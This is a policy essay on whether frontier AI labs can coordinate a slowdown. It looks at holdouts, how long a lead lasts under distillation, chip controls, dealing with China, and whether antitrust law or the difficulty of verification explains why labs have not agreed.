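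Thomas (2026) writes in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that by April 2026 xAI was the only major frontier lab outside the Frontier Model Forum. Five months later Musk signed the White House Accord, so the company was open to at least one joint commitment.

*'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Zuckerberg had the idea for the Accord after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. He circulated a draft before the White House lunch, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Meta, the most prominent holdout from the European code, thus wrote the American text, which has no penalties and no timetable. This fits Barrett's result fairly well, since nearly everyone will join an agreement that requires little of them.

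Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch, but neither company signed. But a missing signature is weak evidence of what a company will do. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that in May Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let the US government test early versions of their models before release. That commitment is more specific than anything in the Accord.

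Meta and xAI each accepted some terms and rejected others, so a drafter can't permanently sort developers into joiners and holdouts. The drafter would learn more by asking each lab which clause it could not accept.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the members of an agreement are three months ahead of an outsider and halve their pace, while the outsider continues at the members' original pace. The gap shrinks by half a month each month, so the outsider catches up in six months. If the members start with a six-month lead, it takes a year.

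In those six months the members make only three months' progress, so they gain three extra months to work on safety, which is exactly the lead they gave up. The same is true at any pace, because slowing down less makes the lead last longer but gains less time each month. Members therefore can't gain more time than their initial lead if an outsider continues at full speed. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would require a lead that long, or outsiders who slow down as well.

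The real lead seems to be shorter than that. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's top models trailed American ones by "several months or more". *America First*, a blog post written soon after the employees' letter on pacing, describes Chinese labs' models as only months behind the frontier. One of them is Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had recently released for anyone to download. In October, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) also put the American lead in research at a few months.

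Public benchmark scores cover only models that outsiders can use. If the leading lab has an unreleased model three months ahead of its public one, a rival that seems three months behind is really six, unless it also has a better unreleased model.

An outsider that learns from members' models would slow down if the members did. It might learn by distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a better one. A lab can distil only a model that already exists and that it can access, so if members release improvements half as fast, there is half as much to copy. Suppose half of an outsider's progress comes from copying and half from its own research. If members halved their pace, its progress from copying would also halve, and the outsider would advance at 75 per cent of its old speed.

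| Share of the outsider's progress that comes from copying | Outsider's speed | A three-month lead lasts | A six-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6 months | 12 months |
| Half | 75% | 12 months | 24 months |
| Three quarters | 62.5% | 24 months | 48 months |
| All | 50% | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |

The slowdown would not be immediate, because the outsider could first learn what it had not yet learned from models already on sale.

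*America First* uses this reasoning to consider whether the United States could slow the whole field without a treaty. It treats the idea as speculation and proposes measuring how much each foreign release depends on American models. Chinese labs also do original work, and American labs have adopted several of their techniques.

There is some indirect evidence that copying matters. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If nothing else affected their relative speed, an American lab at half pace would still move at 95 per cent of the Chinese lab's speed, and a three-month lead would last more than nine years. But Chinese labs would also have been falling further behind every month, and the rough estimates from April and October don't show this. Either they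 get a lot of their progress from American models, or their own research is faster than Parrack's figures imply. Members could safely slow down for long only if the first explanation is correct.

Theft is a worse form of copying. Parrack warns that a country that stole a model's weights could take over much or all of the American lead overnight. If members released less while still improving their internal models, distillation would slow, but the models would become more valuable to steal. Members with a lead to protect therefore have a selfish reason to accept strict security standards, apart from any promise to one another.

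### Making membership a condition

Treaties usually remedy this with a clause that delays entry into force until certain parties have signed. In the example with b at 1.5, suppose the agreement takes effect only if all five labs sign. A lab then gets 3.5 if it signs and nothing if it refuses.

The other four labs might not carry out their threat to withdraw. They would get 2 each by going ahead without the holdout, which is better than nothing, so the holdout can expect them to drop the clause, leaving it with 6. The threat is more credible when the remaining labs would refuse to slow down while a particular rival stayed outside the agreement. This is probably true when the rival is one of the strongest labs and false when it is a weaker one, so the clause should name only the labs whose absence would make the others withdraw.

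Requiring every developer on a long list to join also gives each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, needs ratification by 44 named states and has never entered into force. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change instead needed ratification by 55 parties, including enough industrialised countries to account for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which gave Russia bargaining power. A threshold based on labs' compute would work similarly, and Google or OpenAI would probably be in Russia's position.

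*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats only the United States and China as essential parties. In its draft agreement, they lead a coalition of states and are the first members of an executive council, which other countries can join later. Two parties can reach a decision quickly, but countries with no voice in the council may see little reason to accept its rules.

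The parties should also agree on when the limits end. A lab will sign more readily if it knows it can leave, and a six-month term would commit it to much less than an open-ended promise. But an end date doesn't guarantee that parties will stay until then. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States extended their last nuclear arms treaty for five years, a month before it was due to expire, but Russia later suspended its participation, alleging American non-compliance.

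### Limits that loosen when an outsider comes close

Members could choose to slow down only while they are comfortably ahead of outside developers. Suppose they halve their pace with a six-month lead and return to full speed when it falls to two months. They slow down for eight months and gain four extra months. If they start with a three-month lead and return to full speed at one month, they gain only two.

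An escape clause that releases members when an outsider is close to overtaking them makes joining much less risky, because no member has to stay bound while it falls behind. The labs' own safety policies already contain clauses of this kind, so their lawyers would find it familiar. But the clause releases every member at once, when several developers are close together and a race is most dangerous. It also gives any member that is tired of waiting a reason to exaggerate the outsider's progress. The outsider's published scores won't reliably show how far it has got, since it may have tuned its model to the benchmarks.

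The auditor should therefore run its own tests on the outsider's model, which is easy if the weights are public, and compare the results with those of members' unreleased models. An outsider could still deceive everyone by hiding its best model. Drafters could also loosen the limits on members in steps, for instance from half to three quarters of full speed, while keeping safety testing and inspections in force throughout.

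### Cutting off chips and cloud access

Other remedies are meant to slow the outsider. Frontier training needs chips that few companies make, and a developer that can't buy them may be able to rent them abroad. Unlike the clauses of an agreement, controls on chip sales and rentals can work without the outsider's consent.

Labs should not try to cut off a domestic rival's supply of chips. If four labs asked Nvidia to refuse chips to a fifth, a court might well regard it as a group boycott, which is an antitrust offence. A government can restrict supplies lawfully, but it would have to justify doing so to one of its own companies. Even then, the outsider could keep using the chips it already owns, and better methods would let it do more with them.

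Governments already restrict some foreign developers' access to advanced chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Members can also restrict access to their models, which would reduce distillation. In September 2025 Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies from using its models, wherever they operate, and according to Chhabra it was the only frontier lab to do so. Those companies could still distill competitors' models, so this restriction works properly only if all members adopt it.

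### Pressure from customers and insurers

Large buyers such as hospitals and banks could refuse to buy from developers that have not joined the agreement. They can do this without waiting for Congress, and a holdout loses sales as soon as it tries to sell a model. However, as members hold back, the holdout's model gradually becomes the better product, which will tempt those buyers to abandon the policy. A boycott also does not stop a holdout from using its best model internally, and a lab that expects a decisive lead may not care much about this year's sales.

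Insurers could charge holdouts more or refuse to cover them, but Thomas doubts that insurance can do much about catastrophic risk. A lab expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it anyway, so it discounts the damages, and insurers can't easily judge risks that depend on secret data and quickly go out of date. They also can't cover the losses. The whole pool of private American nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft. Cyber insurers eventually improved their customers' security, but mostly by insisting on basic measures such as prompt software updates. This suggests insurers could make a holdout adopt minimum safeguards, but probably couldn't limit its pace of development.

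### A law that binds every developer

Within one country, a law can require every developer to join an agreement. Thomas proposes a system modeled on American stockbroking, where every broker-dealer must belong to FINRA, an industry body that writes and enforces rules under a federal regulator. Congress would require every developer above certain levels of compute, revenue or research spending to join a similar body, built on the Frontier Model Forum. The body could fine a member, suspend a model or, in extreme cases, shut a developer down. Its board would include both members and independent directors, and a new federal agency would make the final decision on its rules.

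Minor changes, such as updated tests, could take effect at once, and the agency could reverse them for a limited period. This would suit AI better than a statute that Congress had to amend whenever a measure went out of date.

The main objection is that the labs might end up governing themselves. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while an AI body might have a dozen, each with a lot of political influence. Thomas accepts the danger but thinks so few firms would also be easier to watch. Congress would have to pass the law first. The law couldn't compel a lab in Beijing, although it could keep that lab's products out of the American market.

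### China as the hardest case

American courts can't enforce a contract against Moonshot, and the Chinese government can direct its companies in ways that Washington can't. The agreement to share information about AI dangers, which Condon reported in September, and the new incident hotline brought the two governments a little closer. IFP, an American think tank, wants the United States to use this dialogue to draft joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures, so that a deal is at least possible later. The technical checks a deal would need are still at the pilot stage.

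Washington has also relaxed one of its chip controls. In January it lifted its ban on selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China, subject to a 25 per cent levy, but nobody had completed a sale by May, partly because of China's own policy, according to a commentary in The Washington Times.

China can't quickly replace American chips with its own. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that China's leading chipmaker will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, and that Chinese labs will still rely partly on smuggling. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the export controls and the zero-sum thinking behind them.

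The controls also complicate a deal. Amodei wants to coordinate with China while keeping the chip controls. But *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must use the threat of throttling to obtain a mutual one. Such a threat works only if America would withdraw it in return for compliance. If the controls stay whatever China does, China's only gain from pacing is a lower risk of catastrophe. That might be enough for a government that feared the risk, but Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) doubted that Chinese leaders really believed in superintelligence.

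Whether American labs should refuse an agreement among themselves because of China depends on how much the agreement would cost. Astral Codex Ten estimated that the safety laws then under discussion would add about 1 per cent to the cost of training, and the next round perhaps another 1 per cent. Together, these would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8 times. On those figures, China is a poor reason to reject common tests, incident reports or security standards, and security standards would help protect the American lead.

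The 1 per cent estimate doesn't apply to halving the pace. Parrack still thinks the United States is far enough ahead to slow down, because its real advantage is having about nine times China's compute rather than a few months' lead in research. A steadier pace might also avoid setbacks such as OpenAI's forced pauses and its cancelled release.

Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American labs could not. If five American labs shared their country's total equally, each would have 1.8 times China's total and, on Parrack's relation between compute and speed, would do research about 1.35 times as fast. At half pace, its three-month lead would then last about a year instead of nine. That is long enough for a six-month agreement, but not for an open-ended one.

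Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but questions how much a lead is worth. A slightly better model does not obviously bring military dominance, which also depends on manufacturing, energy and alliances. If Bauschard is right, losing a few months matters less than Trump and Amodei suppose. But if recursive self-improvement can make a small lead decisive, those months matter a great deal, and so does the danger of losing control of the AI that provides that lead.

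Some people cite China mainly because it is a convenient argument against safety rules. Astral Codex Ten points out that several loud opponents of such rules also favoured selling China advanced chips, which by one estimate would have cut America's advantage in compute from at least tenfold to about twofold. If a lab cites China as its reason for refusing an agreement, its rivals could test this by offering a six-month agreement that lapses as soon as an auditor finds a Chinese model within a month of the frontier. If the lab still refuses, China is probably not its main reason.

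## Would labs still fail to agree if antitrust risk were removed?

Antitrust law, like China, may be a lab's real reason for refusing an agreement or only an excuse. We can't observe what labs would do without the law, but they have already had the chance to agree on many things, ranging from legally safe to risky and from easy to nearly impossible for rivals to check. Which of these they have accepted is evidence of what stops them from accepting more.

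### What each explanation predicts

If antitrust law is the obstacle, we should expect labs to cooperate freely wherever cooperation is clearly lawful. Hard-to-check promises should be no rarer than others, because legal approval doesn't depend on whether rivals could detect a breach. If verification is the obstacle, hard-to-check promises should be missing even when they are lawful, while easily checked ones should appear even at some legal risk. If labs don't want to restrain themselves, they should avoid even promises that are lawful and easy to check.

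| Kind of term | If the law is the obstacle | If verification is the obstacle | If labs are unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low legal risk, easy to check | Present | Present | Missing |
| Low legal risk, hard to check | Present | Missing | Missing |
| High legal risk, easy to check | Missing | Present | Missing |
| High legal risk, hard to check | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The most debated terms, such as a joint pause in training, belong in the bottom row, where all three explanations predict the same outcome. The absence of a joint pause therefore can't show which explanation is right. The top row can reveal unwillingness to agree, but only the two mixed rows can distinguish legal obstacles from verification problems.

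### Sorting the terms

| | Easy for rivals to check | Hard for rivals to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Low legal risk** | Publish safety frameworks; test each other's public models; attend a standards body | Report incidents to one another; meet security standards; monitor internal AI agents; run common tests on unreleased models |
| **High legal risk** | Delay releases together; agree not to sell a certain kind of product; refuse together to supply a customer | Pause training together; cap compute; limit pretraining loss; limit AI-run research |

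The legal judgements are rough, and are based on whether a promise restricts what labs develop or sell. In 2025, Felstead listed forms of cooperation that include joint testing, incident sharing, pooling compute for safety work, and a pause. Only the pause restricts output directly.

A term can also move from one cell to another. Common tests carry little legal risk while each lab decides for itself how to respond to a bad result, but much more once labs promise one another not to release a model that fails.

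### What labs have accepted

Labs have already accepted a fair number of terms that are lawful and easy to check. They have published safety frameworks, tested each other's public models and promised in the White House Accord to meet regularly. This is only weak evidence against the idea that labs refuse all cooperation, because they give up little by accepting these terms. Anthropic and OpenAI gave up more when they let in embedded evaluators, though each decided to do so on its own.

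Labs seem to have made agreements that are lawful but hard to check. The Accord's signatories promised internal controls that no rival can see. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had a voluntary information-sharing arrangement since March 2025, although Felstead found very few public details of how it works. On a simple reading, these promises contradict the view that labs fail to agree because they can't verify each other's compliance.

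However, a lab loses nothing by signing a promise it doesn't intend to keep if nobody can check, so such signatures are weak evidence of trust. Better evidence would be labs accepting hard-to-check terms that would hurt an honest signatory if its rivals cheated, such as expensive security standards with a fixed deadline or common tests on every internal model. Labs have accepted neither, although the law would probably allow both, so the law can't be the whole explanation for their failure to agree.

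Labs have also made no joint promise to delay releases. Antitrust risk explains this better than difficulty of verification does, because rivals would see a release the day it happened. But this is limited evidence that antitrust risk prevents agreement, because a release delay wouldn't restrict internal use and labs may not have wanted one. Altman, Amodei and Pachocki have all proposed limits on development instead, which carry antitrust risk and are hard to verify.

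Unwillingness would explain both gaps, but labs sometimes accept setbacks unilaterally. OpenAI halted some of its training twice in 2026, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that Amodei had disclosed a delay at Anthropic too. These steps don't show that either lab would accept a long slowdown. The sample is also tiny, since the same few companies account for nearly every entry in the table. Some terms may be missing only because serious talks began so recently.

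### The autumn of 2026

In 2024 the two federal competition agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. On 23 February 2026 they opened a public inquiry into what should replace them. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, replied that collaboration in AI can promote competition. It wanted the agencies to look for harms such as restricted output and suppressed innovation. Critics would describe an agreed slowdown in roughly those terms.

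In July, Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill for a narrow antitrust exemption that would let labs share information about threats, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Around the same time or soon after, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing a common standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks began before Amodei spoke publicly about coordination.

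On 12 September Amodei published his first essay on pacing. He wrote that it would help for the US government to mediate "or at least enable" discussions between labs. He thought the government did not need to take part, but would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably the same day, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

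Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not believe it had to wait for an exemption or legislation. On 15 September its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been in contact with Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks. IT之家's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought such coordination needed no exemption, and that Lehane compared it to aviation, where companies have long helped one another with safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three labs were considering a body modelled on the regulator of American stockbrokers.

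On the same day, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He argued that the regulations would keep new competitors out while the exemption would let existing companies coordinate. He said this was his personal opinion and that the president would set policy. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

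Companies also asked for much more than Amodei's narrow waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

| Matter | State by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amodei's narrow waiver | Not granted; his November essay proposed legislation |
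| Standards body | Going ahead, with a launch planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027 |
| Buist v. Anthropic | Apparently no ruling yet |
| Broad exemption | Not granted; the administration dismissed the idea |
| Banks–Schiff bill | Apparently not passed |
| New federal guidelines | Antitrust experts were still asking for guidance in mid-November |

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, in a federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, and they want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this makes subscriptions worth less. They ask for an injunction and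 for triple damages, which a successful antitrust plaintiff can normally claim.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs built their complaint almost entirely from public statements, without leaked e-mails or secret witnesses. It quotes their claim that the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They also argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows they meant to do it anyway.

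The plaintiffs are in effect suing over the agreement whose absence this section tries to explain, so their weak point is whether there was any agreement. Under Supreme Court precedent, they need facts that plausibly suggest one, and similar behavior by rivals is not enough. Four executives said that a slower pace would be good, but none of them promised to train a smaller model or delay a release. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up, so it would also be hard to show that subscribers had already lost anything.

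A real agreement would give plaintiffs a much better case. Suppose that 40 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a joint slowdown made the service worth 10 per cent less for a year. The damages would be $960 million, or $2.9 billion when tripled, and each company would be liable for the whole sum. Anthropic spends about $2.9 billion on compute and infrastructure every four weeks. A lab could survive such a judgment, though the court could also order it to abandon the agreement.

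### The case that antitrust matters in its own right

Antitrust law can deter labs from making an agreement even if they would eventually win in court. Felstead points out that a lab's general counsel has to consider years of litigation, class actions by customers, and suits by state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of what the federal government decides. So a favorable letter from the Justice Department would not have prevented a suit like Buist. If an essay and a few approving replies can lead to a lawsuit within a week, a signed contract with quotas and penalties would almost certainly lead to several lawsuits.

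Antitrust law has also been used against agreements to slow technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for allegedly conspiring to hold back devices that reduce smog, and they settled the same year. A joint pause might even be illegal per se. A deliberate breach of the Sherman Act can also be a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, although prosecutors normally reserve criminal charges for secret cartels. An executive might accept a company fine much more readily than a small chance of prison.

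The antitrust concern also predates the labs' talk of pacing. Felstead quotes a 2024 submission in which Anthropic asked regulators to clarify which kinds of safety coordination antitrust law permits. Two years later, Anthropic still had no answer. Such a request is easy to make, so it is weak evidence of motive, but Anthropic made it before there was a slowdown it might have wanted an excuse to avoid.

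The strongest part of this case concerns timing. Labs have to discuss a limit before they can agree on how to check it. If their lawyers stop them from discussing training plans, they will never design the checks. An outsider will then see that verification is missing, although the first cause was legal. Felstead therefore says the legal difficulty comes before the design questions.

### The case that it is an excuse

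The best evidence on the other side is the labs' own conduct, which suggests they can tolerate the legal risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google talked for weeks without an antitrust waiver, and they paused only briefly after the suit, if at all. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they are going ahead with the standards body without government oversight.

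Many antitrust specialists also think the labs have more freedom than they claim. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says several existing routes offer different degrees of protection. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked experts in November how the law should treat rivals who agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities. Most opposed a special exemption but would welcome guidance. One respondent recalled industries that had used safety as a pretext for standards that harmed competition.

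Several panellists recommended the business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan that a company has described to it. In 2020 the agencies aimed to answer such requests within seven days when they concerned the pandemic. A lab that wanted to know whether it could sign a particular agreement could submit a draft. Doing so would take little effort and would be better evidence of the lab's sincerity than asking Congress for something it is unlikely to grant.

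The breadth of the exemption is also suspicious. Amodei wanted permission for certain conversations, whereas a broad exemption could protect companies that went on to fix prices. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse, and Ferguson's argument about protecting incumbents supports this view. But honest labs would also ask for safety rules and an exemption together, since they would want rules that bind holdouts and permission to coordinate in the meantime. The combination is a good reason to read the draft carefully, but it doesn't show what the labs intend.

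Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different terms in mind. Altman was talking about starting work on common safety requirements, which belongs in the low-risk row, and he is probably right that this needs no exemption. Felstead's article is about a joint pause. Even on the Chamber's panel, one expert who wanted only guidance thought that the Supreme Court's engineers decision might forbid courts to weigh safety against lost competition. Antitrust risk is therefore a fairly good reason for the lack of a joint pause, but it hardly justifies the lack of common tests.

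### How checks create legal risk

Antitrust risk and the difficulty of verification make each other worse. To check one another, labs would want to exchange figures on compute, lists of training runs and plans for the next few months. That exchange would alarm a competition authority. If OpenAI learned that Anthropic's next model would finish training in March, it would know whether Anthropic was keeping to the agreed pace. It would also know that it faced no strong new competitor until spring, so it could postpone its own launch or keep its prices up.

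The agencies once had a rule for exchanges they considered harmless. Under their 1996 statements on health care, which they withdrew in 2023, competitors could normally share data on prices and costs if an outsider collected the data, the data were more than three months old, and at least five companies contributed. No company could account for more than a quarter of any figure, and it had to be impossible to tell who had reported what. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), by the technology think tank ITIF, urged the agencies to restore this rule as a starting point and add further protection for data that are combined, anonymous or old.

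Such a rule would help labs compare safety methods, but it would be almost useless for catching a lab that cheats. Suppose five labs of equal size report their compute and one secretly uses 30 per cent more than the agreement allows. The average rises by 6 per cent, but the other labs can't tell from it which lab is responsible. The delay is just as harmful, because the first month's figures could not circulate until the end of the fourth month. If an inspection and a ruling took another 24 days, a lab that needed six months of secret work to gain a decisive lead would by then be about five weeks away from it.

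Enforcement creates a similar conflict. Like a cartel member, a lab that suspects its agreement is unlawful can't count on suing a rival that breaks it or collecting the rival's forfeited deposit. Written penalties would also be good evidence for an antitrust plaintiff.

Lawyers and engineers therefore want opposite changes to a draft. If the lawyers prevail, the labs get a vague joint statement without numbers or penalties, which carries little legal risk but is easy to break. The White House Accord looks much like this, although the labs might have chosen such weak terms even without legal advice.

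### Outsiders who can ease both problems

An outside evaluator who tells rivals only whether a lab has complied solves most of the information-sharing problem. The evaluator can use current figures, because the people at rival labs who set prices and launch dates never see them.

This doesn't make the limit itself lawful. Felstead warns that even if each lab signs separately with the same auditor, one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work. Apple signed separate contracts with five book publishers, but in 2013 a federal judge still found that it had conspired with them to raise the price of e-books. The auditor could also be liable, as AC-Treuhand was for helping cartels in Europe.

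Guidance from the antitrust agencies would help a little. In Lawfare, Felstead suggested that the agencies could say they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Labs may also use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. If competitors notify the agencies of a joint research venture, courts must apply the rule of reason to it, and a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, not three times that amount. The act might suit shared tests or a joint laboratory for studying deception in models. But it doesn't cover agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, so it can't protect a pause.

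*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* proposes instead that engineers form a professional body, as doctors and lawyers have, with a code of ethics that forbids members to build unsafe AI. The Supreme Court has sometimes treated the rules of learned professions more leniently than other agreements between competitors. The paper gives three conditions for such treatment: a professional body must issue the rule, the rule must not directly affect price or output, and it must correct a market failure, such as customers' inability to judge safety for themselves. The paper claims only that there is a respectable argument for applying the rule of reason, and does not promise that the code would survive it.

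A professional code would also make verification a little easier, because it would bind the people who see what a lab trains. An engineer who risked losing a licence might refuse to work on a secret run. But AI engineers are not currently licensed. A rule to halt training at a set level would also affect output quite directly, so it would probably fail the paper's second condition.

A government body could do more than any of these. If a statute set the limits, labs would not need an agreement with one another, and an agency could inspect and fine them without their consent. The labs' planned standards body resembles the stockbrokers' regulator in form, but without government oversight it lacks that regulator's most useful legal feature, possible protection from antitrust law. The Supreme Court has held that securities regulation can displace antitrust law where a federal agency closely supervises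 the conduct.

The president could also act without a new statute. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors when national defence requires them, and it gives companies that follow such an agreement a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Officials oversee the meetings, so rivals would have at least one outside witness. It is uncertain whether an agreement to slow AI development could qualify, and an administration that talks of labs trying to protect themselves from competition is unlikely to try it.

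### Whether cartels show that the law is no obstacle

The producers of lysine and citric acid knew their agreements were illegal but made them anyway, because they could count one another's sales. This suggests that rivals who can monitor each other will agree whatever the law says, and that labs have failed to agree because they can't monitor each other.

A European case is closer to AI, because the companies agreed to hold back technology. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly and agreed on the size of their cars' tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. They could have cleaned the exhaust better than the law required, but they avoided competing to do so. Compliance was easy to check, since anyone can measure the tank of a car on sale. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a combined €875 million. Daimler, which had reported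 the others, avoided a fine of about €727 million.

These cases show that antitrust law does not make agreement impossible. But the law may still deter some groups, and the records can't rule this out because they leave out the cartels it prevented. For every group of producers that shared its sales figures, there may be several that could have done so but decided against it on legal advice.

Labs also could not keep a safety agreement secret as a cartel can, because auditors would work on it, staff would have to know its terms, and part of its purpose would be to reassure the public. A cartel that earns an extra $100 million a year and faces a 10 per cent yearly chance of a $500 million penalty gains $50 million a year on average. If a lawsuit against the labs were certain and they had a 30 per cent chance of losing it, the same penalty would cost them $150 million on average, with no years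 of secret profit to offset it.

Cartels also make their members money, whereas a lab that slows down gives up sales. This difference is smaller than it looks, because if labs could all safely spend a tenth less on compute, they might save more than they lost in sales. That makes Ferguson's suspicion reasonable. But if labs would profit from a slowdown, the cartel argument is also stronger, because they would have a motive to agree secretly. There is no sign that they have. Perhaps they fear the law, or perhaps none trusts the others to stop, and we can't tell which from the cartel cases.

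### What an exemption would change

If Congress passed a broad antitrust exemption, labs could agree on a joint release delay within weeks, because it would not require inspectors. If they did, antitrust law had probably been holding them back. If they still had no agreement after a year, either the law had not been holding them back or they had never thought a release delay worth having.

A limit on compute or capability would take longer, because most of the obstacles to a strong agreement would remain at first. The labs would still lack trusted power meters, comparable measures of pretraining loss and evaluators with equal access at every lab. They would also have to worry about labs that refused to join. An American exemption would not protect them from European competition law, which the European Commission applies to agreements that affect European customers, wherever the companies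 are based.

If an agreement needs several things at once, no single obstacle explains the lack of one, and removing antitrust risk could still leave agreement unlikely. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 60 per cent chance that the labs are willing, a 30 per cent chance that checks are good enough, and a 40 per cent chance that lawyers approve, and that these are independent. The chance of an agreement is then about 7 per cent. An antitrust exemption raises it to 18 per cent, perfect verification raises it to 24 per cent, and both together raise it to 60 per cent.

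The independence assumption understates the effect of an antitrust exemption. Labs that could talk freely about training plans could design checks together, share the cost of testing them, and agree on penalties that a court would enforce. Some of the exemption's effect would therefore come later, through better verification. Better verification would do much less to reduce antitrust risk, since it would make an agreement easier to prove.

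The labs' own standards body will provide a test of this question sooner than Congress is likely to. Its members could adopt security standards and incident reporting with little legal risk. If they also let outsiders inspect each lab's compliance and set substantial penalties for violations, they will have gone beyond the soft promises labs have made so far. If the body instead publishes standards and lets each member judge its own compliance, antitrust law will be a poor explanation for that choice.
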